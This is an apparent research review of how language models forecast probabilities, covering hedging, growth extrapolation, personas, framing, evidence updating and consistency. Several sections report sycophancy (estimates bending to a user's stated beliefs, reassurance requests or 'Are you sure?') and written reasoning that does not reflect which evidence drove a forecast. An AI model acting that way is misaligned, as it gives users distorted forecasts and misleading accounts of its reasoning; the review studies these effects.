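The best evidence that models hedge towards 50% comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a model may give 60% when the true probability is 85%. Multiplying the log-odds of the system's forecasts by about 1.73, which moves them away from 50%, improved its Brier score on a set of ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so the original forecasts had been too close to 50%.

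The hedging was milder than their example suggests. Multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by 2.27 worked best on their data, and this turns a forecast of 68% into 85%. Forecasting 68% when 85% is right adds about 0.03 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.06 for forecasting 60%.

It is also unclear how much of this hedging came from the model. The superforecasters' predictions also improved, with a best multiplier of 1.72. The AI forecasts in the comparison were averages of ten runs, and averages tend to be too close to 50% even when the individual forecasts are sound. If ten people each say 70% because each knows a different reason to expect a strike, the ten reasons together support a probability above 70%.

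A year later, an overlapping team tried the same correction on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on questions from May to July 2026. Lowering every forecast by a fixed proportion slightly improved the original score, to 0.1498. A smaller shift away from 50% might still have helped, but this system clearly hedged less than the correction assumes.

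Football forecasts show no general hedging either. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that the combined forecasts of seven model versions broadly matched how often results occurred, with no consistent bias. Reports from 2024 that models avoided probabilities below 5% are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones studied.

### Too much faith in growth

Models can also hedge too little when forecasting quantities that grow rapidly. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and asked for a range of possible future values. A public health measure later brought the case numbers down. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop,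 more capable models tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.61.

The more capable models erred mainly in their upper estimates, the values they gave a 10% chance of being exceeded. They identified the exponential growth and projected it much further, while their lower estimates stayed about the same. The pattern also appeared in records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, which Merrill and colleagues had not selected by outcome. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead.

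Claude Opus 4.6 made an extreme error of this kind on Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. In the New York case, the same model calculated that turnout would pass the threshold and then discounted the result. So its errors don't all come from excessive caution.

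Yes-or-no questions can miss this problem. If a model is asked whether an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, raising its upper estimate from 10,000 to a million may hardly change the probability it gives, but a hospital planning for the worst case would prepare very differently. Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts from a simulated strategy game in two ways. More capable models did better when the score used a single threshold and worse when it covered the whole range of outcomes.

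When the researchers named the country and starting date of Covid-19 data, more capable models became the better forecasters. But naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked.

### Does training make models cautious?

Alur and colleagues suggest that hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. FutureSearch similarly suggests that pressure not to sound overconfident could keep a model from stating a justified conclusion, but neither group tested its explanation.

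There are also reasons to expect models to hedge too little. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty, which would teach models to sound confident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training, including instruction tuning, made token probabilities less well calibrated. One of those studies attributes this to training that concentrates probability on a preferred answer, which raises confidence.

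Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. On long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. There is no sign here that post-training made the models more cautious about growth.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that training can cause caution. The researchers trained models to solve reasoning problems and state their confidence, using a range of reward schemes. Schemes near one end of the range made the models relatively underconfident, while those near the other end made them relatively overconfident.

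This doesn't explain why the Opus agent gave 25% in the New York case. The experiment used problems with known answers, and *Honesty over Accuracy* points out that the developers of leading models don't document their reward functions. To test the explanation, researchers would need to give a model the same forecasting questions before and after post-training and check whether its probabilities moved closer to 50%, or towards predicting no change, than the outcomes justified.

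## Does a persona or audience in the prompt change the estimate?

A persona or audience in the prompt can change the estimate, but the effect depends on the instruction. In controlled tests, telling a model that it is an expert forecaster has made little difference to its accuracy. Giving it the role of an investor or telling it what the user believes can change how it judges the same evidence. Asking it for reassurance may also do this.

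### Which instructions should change the number

Suppose a hospital manager asks how likely the nurses' union is to strike by June, and adds one of these instructions.

| Instruction | Example | Should the probability change? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a certain kind of person | "You are a cautious investor" | No |
| Write for an audience | "Your reader is a government minister" | No, only the vocabulary and detail |
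| Reassure the reader | "Patients are worried, so reassure them" | No, only the tone and emphasis |
| Take account of the user | "I'm on the union's negotiating committee and I expect a strike" | Only as far as this is evidence about the strike |

Asking a model to forecast as a cautious investor does not change how likely a union is to strike. Cautious and bold investors may respond differently to a 30% risk, but the probability is the same for both. Some facts about the user do bear on the event, such as a negotiator's expectation that there will be a strike. A patient's fear of a strike is almost no evidence that one will happen.

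### Expert personas

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt gave the model the persona of a superforecaster. It improved the average Brier score by 0.001 over a plain request for a percentage, across four models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A longer version improved it by 0.002 across six models, including OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real gain of about 0.01.

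The short persona made the models' forecasts more extreme but not measurably more accurate. They were 17 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 13 points for the plain prompt.

Using many personas doesn't seem to help either. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of 2,368 economic experts and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Its forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those from the same prompt without the descriptions. They also varied little between personas. For the next year's inflation, the typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 among the human experts. Averaging thousands of personas is therefore a poor substitute for polling economists who know different things.

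This test may understate the effect of personas, because Iadisernia and Camassa kept only descriptions of neutral experts on European monetary policy. They excluded, for example, an economist described as optimistic about American growth. They also cite an earlier study of an American survey, in which removing personas based on the real participants made forecasts less accurate. In *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), senior and junior economist personas gave systematically different inflation forecasts. The paper attributes the gap to patterns in the model's training text rather than to a change in the model's economic beliefs.

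### Reading the same evidence as a different investor

A persona could change a model's judgement by leading it to look up different evidence or to interpret the same evidence differently. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects using 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies.

Twelve open models gave each report two scores between −1 (bad news for the company) and +1 (good news). One score was meant to be a neutral reading of the evidence, and the other could reflect the investor's outlook. If the outlook changed the neutral score, that was a bias. The researchers compared three set-ups:

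| Set-up | How the model got passages from the report | Where the prompt put the investor's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Role with its own search | A search shaped by the role | In the model's role, such as "you are a short seller" |
| Role with fixed passages | A neutral search | In the model's role |
| User profile with fixed passages | The same neutral search | In a description of the user |

When the model's assigned role also shaped the search, scores differed from the neutral score by 0.20 on average. When the passages were fixed, 69% of that effect remained, so most of the bias came from how the model interpreted the passages. The bias was strongest for short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Telling the model that the user was focused on avoiding losses, instead of telling it to be a short seller, reduced the remaining bias by 51% to 87%, with a median of 73%.

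For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored a report by the chip company AMD, whose revenue had risen 93% in a year. With the cautious user profile, the model gave the report a neutral score of +0.30 and a personalised score of −0.20, so the personalised score reflected the user's caution, as intended.

The reduction probably doesn't come only from where the outlook appeared in the prompt, because the profile was milder than the role. A short seller hopes for bad news, whereas a user who wants to avoid losses worries about it. The averages also cover only the four pairs of roles and profiles with the strongest effects.

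Asaad and colleagues studied scores given to company reports, not probabilities of events, and had no correct score to compare them with, so their results can't show how many points a role would add to a forecast. Still, the results give some reason to prefer "I am a cautious investor" to "you are a cautious investor" when asking for a forecast.

### Reassurance and storytelling

There is much less evidence on audiences. In an informal experiment in April 2025, GPT-4o estimated the chance that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the reader as either a researcher or a policy-maker, with or without a request to reassure them. Each of the four versions of the prompt was run eight times in separate conversations. Asking for reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30 percentage points, while the reader's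 profession made little difference.

If two estimates of the same chance are 30 points apart, at least one must be off by 15 points or more. But this result comes from one question put to one model, which is now old. The question also had no resolution criteria, so the request for reassurance may have led the model to assume an easier definition of "solved". A question about a strike of at least seven days would be harder to reinterpret. Someone who needs a reassuring message can avoid the problem by getting the probability first and asking for the message in a separate conversation.

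Asking a model to write its forecast as fiction can also change the forecast. Some earlier work suggested that stories bring out knowledge that direct questions do not, since GPT-4 predicted Academy Award winners well when asked to write a scene about a family watching the ceremony. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested this idea on 334 Metaculus questions. Twelve models either forecast directly or wrote a script in which two famous forecasters discussed the question on the day it resolved. Both prompts included the same news summaries.

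The script made the Brier score worse for 11 of the 12 models. The score for OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199 (lower is better). On another 130 questions, 10 of the 12 did worse. The two Claude models' estimates also became much too cautious, at about 50% for events that happened about 80% of the time.

The fictional setting may not be the only cause, because the two prompts differed in other ways. The direct prompt had the model weigh factors for and against the event and give a range before its final number. The script prompt stated that the two forecasters were never wrong, because without that line the characters sometimes lamented a failed prediction. The direct prompt also called the model a superforecaster, so the comparison doesn't show whether that label helps.

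### What the user believes

Users often reveal what they expect or hope for. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far this moves recent models' probability estimates. They asked seven questions about the future, such as whether a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease would be approved by 2040. Some prompts contained only the question, while in others the user claimed to work in the field and expressed either optimism or scepticism. They ran each prompt 100 times per model.

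The researchers divided each shift by the largest shift possible in that direction. If a model's usual estimate is 40% and it falls to 30% when the user is sceptical, it has moved a quarter of the way to zero. Estimates from Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 1–7% of the way to 100% when the user was optimistic, but 22–34% of the way to zero when the user was sceptical. An estimate of 40% would therefore rise by at most 4 points or fall by 9 to 14. Estimates from DeepSeek's model moved about halfway in either direction, which would take 40% to around 70% or 20%.

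Some of this movement may be justified, because the user claimed to be an insider. A sceptical insider's opinion may be better evidence than an optimistic one's if people tend to overrate progress in their own field. The results don't show how large the effect is on a typical question, because Phan and colleagues chose questions on which earlier models had moved in both directions.

Another of their questions was how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Models tended to give lower odds when the user planned to invest in an AI company, but in an earlier check, every model also gave lower odds when the user planned to bet on a fall. Telling users what they want to hear could explain the first result but not the second, so testing only the first case would have been misleading.

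Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the weight a model gives to an opinion from the extra weight it gives to the user. They compare a prompt with no opinion, a prompt in which a named person holds an opinion, and a prompt in which the user holds it. Their average results imply roughly these changes to an estimate of 50%:

| Model | Another person expects the outcome | The user expects the outcome |
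|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 48% | 63% |

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly as much weight to a stranger's opinion as to the user's, while the small Llama model shifted its estimate towards an outcome only when it was the user who expected that outcome. The tests covered moral and cultural judgements as well as predictions of how negotiations would end, so they are only partly about forecasting.

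Newer models also seem to treat a user's claim largely as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models exam-style questions along with a user's wrong answer. They told the models either that the user would see the response or that only a private grader would. The user's answer had about the same influence in both cases, which suggests that the models were not simply trying to please the user. However, they also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would count, which could have suppressed any tendency to please.

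A model that resists the user's suggestions can also reject useful information. In a further test, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. But Opus 5 adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A model that gives little weight to a manager's hunch about a strike might also give too little weight to the manager's news that talks have collapsed.

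### Asking again

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the question "Are you sure?" alone led models to change 4–11% of their answers. When the user asserted something false, they changed 15–34%. "Are you sure?" contains no information about whether, for example, nurses will strike.

Some of these answers might have changed without any pressure, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) controlled for this by replaying each conversation without the user's objection. It tested eleven models, mainly on moral judgements. The figures below show how much more often three of them reversed their answer when the objection was present.

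| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |

Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a single susceptibility score can mislead someone who applies a different kind of pressure.

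Both effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions where the model's own answers were divided than on those where it always gave the same answer. This matters for forecasting because many useful questions have probabilities near 50%. But counting reversed answers can exaggerate the change, since a move from 52% to 48% turns a yes into a no even though it would hardly affect a hospital's plans. A test of how pressure affects forecasts should therefore measure how far the percentage moves.

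Forecasts may be especially easy to influence because nobody can check them until later. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, analysed 103,939 replies from eight models in four-turn conversations. How often models gave in to the user depended mainly on how hard the user's claim was to check and whether safety training covered it. They almost never gave up well-established facts (1.3%), but endorsed the user's personal choices in 77% of conversations. Emotional appeals had no more effect than repeating the claim.

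Critical follow-up messages can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), a small Llama 3.1 model became more overconfident after such messages. In many cases where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no change in stated confidence over five turns on factual questions without this pressure, but it used only 15 questions per model.

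In the reassurance experiment, GPT-4o also answered the same question repeatedly within one conversation. Its estimates drifted down when the prompt included a request for reassurance and up when it didn't. Repeating the question in separate conversations is therefore a better way to measure how much an estimate varies, because earlier answers can't influence later ones.

### A new opinion or a new role?

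A model playing Aristotle may write that the Sun orbits the Earth, though it would normally write the opposite. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model's internal representations change too, using truth probes, which try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Persona prompts changed what the models wrote but had little effect on these representations, while some kinds of further training had a larger effect. This fits the idea that a persona prompt mostly makes a model play a part without changing its beliefs, although the study covered beliefs about the world and not forecasts.

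Users can compare a model's answers to see whether a role itself changed an estimate or the reasons given in that role did. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of a nurses' strike, then 65% when told to answer as a union organiser. The user can copy the organiser's reasons into a new conversation, without the role, and ask again. The reasons account for the change if the estimate is still about 65%, and the role does if it returns to 40%. The test needs a new conversation because Huang and Zhang found that models tend to stick to an answer already in the conversation, especially when it comes with an explanation.

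Even if the reasons explain the change, the new estimate may be no better, because an organiser would mention the nurses' anger and leave out the progress in the talks. The user can get a hospital negotiator's reasons in the same way and give the model both lists.

Asking for the organiser's estimate and the model's own estimate in one reply is quicker but less reliable. When Asaad and colleagues asked for separate neutral and personalised scores, about a fifth of the user profile's combined effect on the two scores still appeared in the neutral score.

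## How do wording and choice of evidence change the estimate?

If someone asks a model how likely a union is to strike, and separately how likely it is not to, the two answers should sum to 100%. Many models' answers don't, so the estimate depends partly on which outcome the question is about. Models also sometimes adjust an estimate in the wrong direction when given new evidence, and their written reasoning doesn't always show which evidence affected the estimate.

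### Which outcome the question names

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 inverted pairs, each made up of two separate questions about whether something will happen and whether it will not. The pairs cover exams, business plans, health habits and public policies. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. One question asks for the chance that the student passes the exam, and the other for the chance that the student does not. Cho and Koshiyama score each pair, in percentage points, with a measure they call Skew:

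Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The paper treats a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By that measure, 14 models were optimistic, from Gemini Pro 3.1 at +4.2 to GLM-4.7-flash at +16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7, were pessimistic. The choice of model affected the estimates much more than the language of the question did.

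The formula doesn't support this interpretation. Without the brackets, it becomes:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping success and failure doesn't change Skew, so it measures how much a model favours whichever outcome the question names, good or bad. A model that gave every plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, however over-optimistic those estimates were. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up given a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15, which would count as pessimism.

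Cho and Koshiyama also report separate averages for success and failure for six models from a smaller pilot, and these are more informative. The last column below gives the average of the direct estimate of success and the chance of success implied by the failure estimate.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Chance of success, averaged over both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
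| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 are classed as optimistic, yet on average they gave failure a higher probability than success. Sonnet 4.6 is classed as pessimistic, but its combined estimate is about the same as theirs. The six models are 21 points apart on Skew and only about 5 points apart in the last column, so they differ mainly in how high a probability they give to whichever outcome the question names. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so there is no way to tell whether 46% or 51% is too optimistic.

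Models also fail this test on questions where optimism can't be the cause. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, found that three small open models gave inconsistent answers even about neutral alternatives, such as whether a token was red or blue. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The model's stated probabilities for the two questions summed to 105% on average, but its token probabilities summed to only 74%. By the logic of Skew, the same model would count as optimistic based on its stated probabilities and pessimistic based on its token probabilities. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5's paired answers summed to almost exactly 100%, so some models may have largely overcome the problem.

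Models' estimates become inconsistent when they have to judge a case for themselves. Vocabulary isn't an obvious cause, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that the percentages models attach to "likely" and "unlikely" come closer to summing to 100% than people's do. Simple arithmetic doesn't explain the inconsistency either. When Cho and Koshiyama stated the probability in the scenario, such as a 25% admission rate, the models repeated it and the average offset was zero. Stating a base rate can therefore make estimates more consistent, although a badly chosen rate would pull them towards the wrong number.

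Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. In a small Gemma model it rose from −17.5 to +36.0. These large effects are on the same measure, so they show that post-training can make a model more or less inclined to endorse the outcome named, but not that it makes a model hopeful. For the two larger Llama models, only about 60% of the answers given before post-training were in a usable format.

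This inconsistency also affects real forecasts. Yuan and colleagues paired about 1,600 ForecastBench questions with their opposites and gave both versions to GPT-5.1 with web search. The two answers should sum to 100%, but the root-mean-square gap was about 22 percentage points (a mean squared gap of 0.047). It was about 28 points on market questions and 13 on dataset questions. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so most gaps were probably smaller. Part of the inconsistency was random, since averaging ten runs of each question reduced violations among answers that should sum to 100% by 42%.

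Several models' forecasts on FutureSearch's questions from late 2025 were too high on average. A tendency to endorse the named outcome could help explain this, since most of the questions asked whether something new would happen. Opus 4.6's forecasts also seem to have been too high, but the explanation is less likely there because the model had a negative Skew. Asking the same questions in reverse would help settle whether this tendency is responsible.

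Leading questions can influence simple yes-or-no answers too. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) had nine open models classify legal, medical and financial cases. They varied the wording from "Is this a consumer question?" to "This is not a consumer question, correct?" and sometimes added a selective reason for one answer. Models with good average accuracy could still get almost no case right in every version. This standard is harsh because each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that independently got each version right 90% of the time would get all 54 right in 0.3% of cases.

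### When one more sentence should move the estimate

Cho and Koshiyama also added a single sentence to their scenarios, testing only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A favourable sentence, such as "The founder has 10 years of industry experience", raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while an unfavourable one, such as a statement that the founder had never run a start-up, lowered them by 7 to 10.

They call this susceptibility, but a founder's experience is evidence, and a forecaster who ignored it would be making a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the size of the proper move:

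new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the event will happen ÷ chance of seeing it if the event will not)

Suppose a model puts the chance of a strike at 50% and then learns that the union's members have voted for one. If such votes come before 90% of strikes but also occur in 50% of disputes that end without a strike, they are 1.8 times as likely when a strike follows, and the estimate should rise 14 points to 64%. If the model had started at 5%, the same vote should raise its estimate only to about 9%. The size of the change alone therefore can't show whether the model overreacted. Cho and Koshiyama had no data on how often experienced founders succeed, so their test can't show whether a model overreacted either.

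An estimate clearly shouldn't change when the added sentence has no bearing on the event or repeats something the model has already taken into account. Repetition is easy to miss in news coverage. If five newspapers report the same strike vote and a model treats them as five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, its estimate rises from 50% to 95% instead of 64%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes this kind of double counting in a forecasting agent and a correction that gives each item less weight. How much to correct depends on how much the reports overlap.

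A one-sided selection of facts, like the union organiser's list of reasons, can distort an estimate even if the model weighs each fact correctly.

### Stronger evidence, lower estimate

It is easier to check whether an estimate moves in the right direction than whether it moves by the right amount. Cho and Koshiyama wrote each scenario in four versions, with steadily stronger evidence for or against an outcome. In a question about a strike, for example, support among members might be 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% across the four versions, and the estimated probability of a strike should never fall as support rises.

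In English, five models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of these tests. Opus 4.6, at 29%, did no better than the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Across ten languages, the rate for the three models tested ranged from 26% to 47%, and was highest for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. A model that ignored the evidence and varied its answers at random would go the wrong way about half the time, so the models did use the evidence, but not dependably. The rates don't show how far the estimates moved, and a fall from 62% to 61% would matter much less than a fall from 62% to 45%.

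The same five models rarely committed the conjunction fallacy, which is giving two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. Three models never did this, and the other two did it in at most 10% of tests. Passing this check therefore does little to show that a model will respond sensibly as evidence accumulates.

Other work also finds that models update poorly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, report that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models update too cautiously and inconsistently. It also argues against using the size of updates as a measure of skill. If an event happens, a forecaster who started at 85% had less room to move up than one who started at 40%, even though the first started closer to the outcome.

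### What news adds

News articles mix useful evidence with repetition, speculation and irrelevant material. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025. The models answered each question first from memory, then with up to ten news extracts that predated the question. The table shows how often they were right, averaged over the four models.

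| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% |

News made little difference overall because gains in some subjects offset losses in others. With 25 questions per subject, even the larger changes are uncertain.

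The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy than these percentages. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had always given its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, its score could not have exceeded 0.34, even with complete certainty in every wrong answer. The prompt asked for a "confidence" without making clear whether this meant confidence in the answer or the probability of a yes. In the published examples, one "no" has a confidence of 0.34 and another has 0.85, so models probably reported confidence in the answer in some cases and the probability of a yes in others.

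News can mislead a model. In one example, a model working from memory predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After it was given headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it switched to predicting that they would, and it was wrong. The headlines described a possibility, but the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline. This error resembles the cases in which an agent treated a leader's announcement as a settled decision.

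In another case, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but switched to the wrong answer after being given information about record highs. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement because the model's confidence in its new answer was only 0.54, and an index close to a threshold can easily end up on either side.

In the clearest mistake, the model misread an acronym. The question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Answering from memory, the model took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly said yes. When a news search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model answered as if the question were about that show. Full resolution criteria that spelled out the name would probably have prevented this.

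### Who chooses the evidence

A model can forecast worse from a good summary than from its own research. For the 1,417 BTF-2 questions, Liptay and colleagues gave four models research summaries that an earlier system had compiled from the live web, and the models could not look anything up. The table compares their Brier scores with the scores the same models got as agents doing their own research.

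| Model | Own research (lower is better) | Supplied summaries (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 lost its lead when the models worked from fixed summaries instead of searching for evidence themselves. It went from 0.012 ahead of Gemini to 0.012 behind, while the other models' scores barely changed. Liptay and colleagues conclude that Opus finds information the summaries lack. That is probably right, although a model that searches can also follow up its own doubts, which it can't do with a fixed summary. A ranking of models based on supplied evidence may therefore not hold for models that search.

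Forecasts can also change while their Brier scores stay similar. With the summaries, GPT-5.4 was better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and its refinement rose from 0.057 to 0.068. But its percentages became less reliable, and its calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.026, which more than cancelled the gain. Grok changed in the same way, though its gain and loss almost balanced. The summaries evidently contained facts that these two agents had missed.

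### Does the written reasoning show which evidence mattered?

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation reflects the evidence behind its forecast. They gave Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, 354 questions with accompanying news articles. The questions were open-ended, so the model gave an answer and its confidence in it. The researchers then removed one article at a time and asked again.

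In 460 of 1,303 tests, removing an article changed the model's confidence by more than five points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning differed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Across all the tests, larger changes in confidence were only weakly associated with larger changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.22).

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The researchers averaged only three answers per prompt, so some of the 460 changes could be due to chance, in which case we wouldn't expect the explanation to change. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit. Still, the explanation was a poor guide to which articles had changed the forecast.

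The model disclosed its use of planted evidence much more often, but it was far too easy to mislead. When the researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of them. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5%, so a reader could usually have seen where the forecast came from.

Explanations can be a poor guide partly because the model may have largely settled on its forecast before writing them. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer without writing any reasoning first. On the main test set, it gave the same answer that it most often reached with reasoning on 67% of questions, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning improved accuracy by only about two points. Both forecasters are specialised models, so explanations from general-purpose models may be more or less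 faithful.

A user can check more directly how much a source influences the estimate by asking the same question several times with the source and several times without it, each time in a new conversation.

### Gains, losses and advice

Wording can also affect what a model recommends when it is given a probability. A doctor could say that a treatment has a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, stating the chances both ways. The models recommended for or against the action, or said they were uncertain, and rated its risk from 1 to 5.

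The recommendation differed between the success and failure wordings in 32.4% of cases. It switched between yes and no in only 0.6%, and nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" with the success wording to "no" with the failure wording. The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. The failure wording raised the risk rating most when success was unlikely, by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 points at 80%.

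Stating both probabilities almost removed the effect. In a smaller test with three models and 32 decisions, the failure wording raised the average risk rating by 0.363 points when the prompt gave only one probability. When it gave both, the difference was −0.010. The recommendation changed in 34.2% of cases with one probability and in 6.7% with both. The lower rate is about how often the models changed their recommendation when given the same prompt twice. Telling the models to look past the wording was less effective, and the recommendation still changed in 22.8% of cases.

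These results concern advice, not estimates, since the prompt supplied the probability. They also measure consistency, and a model can give the same bad advice both times. They still matter because people often ask for a forecast and then for a recommendation. A hospital manager told that a strike is 30% likely can avoid this source of inconsistency by writing "a 30% chance of a strike and a 70% chance of no strike" when asking what to do.

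## How do models differ on contested questions?

Leading models often give different answers to the same contested question, and some shift their estimates by a few percentage points when the question mentions their developer. Models also often agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they learned from much of the same text. Without an outcome to score the answers against, comparing them can reveal bias and inconsistency but can't show which model is right.

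### Testing without an outcome

In April 2025, a writer informally asked six models how likely it was that great powers, particularly the United States and China, would need to reconcile to some extent to prevent a catastrophe involving AI and engineered diseases. The answers ranged from 75% to 85%, and the writer presented them as a consensus.

The design can't support that conclusion. The prompt opened with a summary of the argument for reconciliation, and the writer didn't test the question without that argument or with one against it. Each model answered once, and the writer had refined the prompt on Gemini, one of the models compared. The question also had no resolution criteria, so "necessary" could have meant different things in different answers.

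A better test would ask each model the same question many times. Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap between single answers from two such models then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, even if the models agree on average. With 100 answers from each, the gap between their averages has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so a five-point gap probably reflects a real difference between the models. The test should also ask about both outcomes, since the differences between developers in OptimismBench came largely from how readily each model endorsed whichever outcome the question named.

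Changing an irrelevant detail gives the clearest result. Nobody may know the right probability, but the right change in the estimate is zero.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two models can agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that both models accept:

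p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 4%. If the correlation is 0.4, that share is 10.4%.

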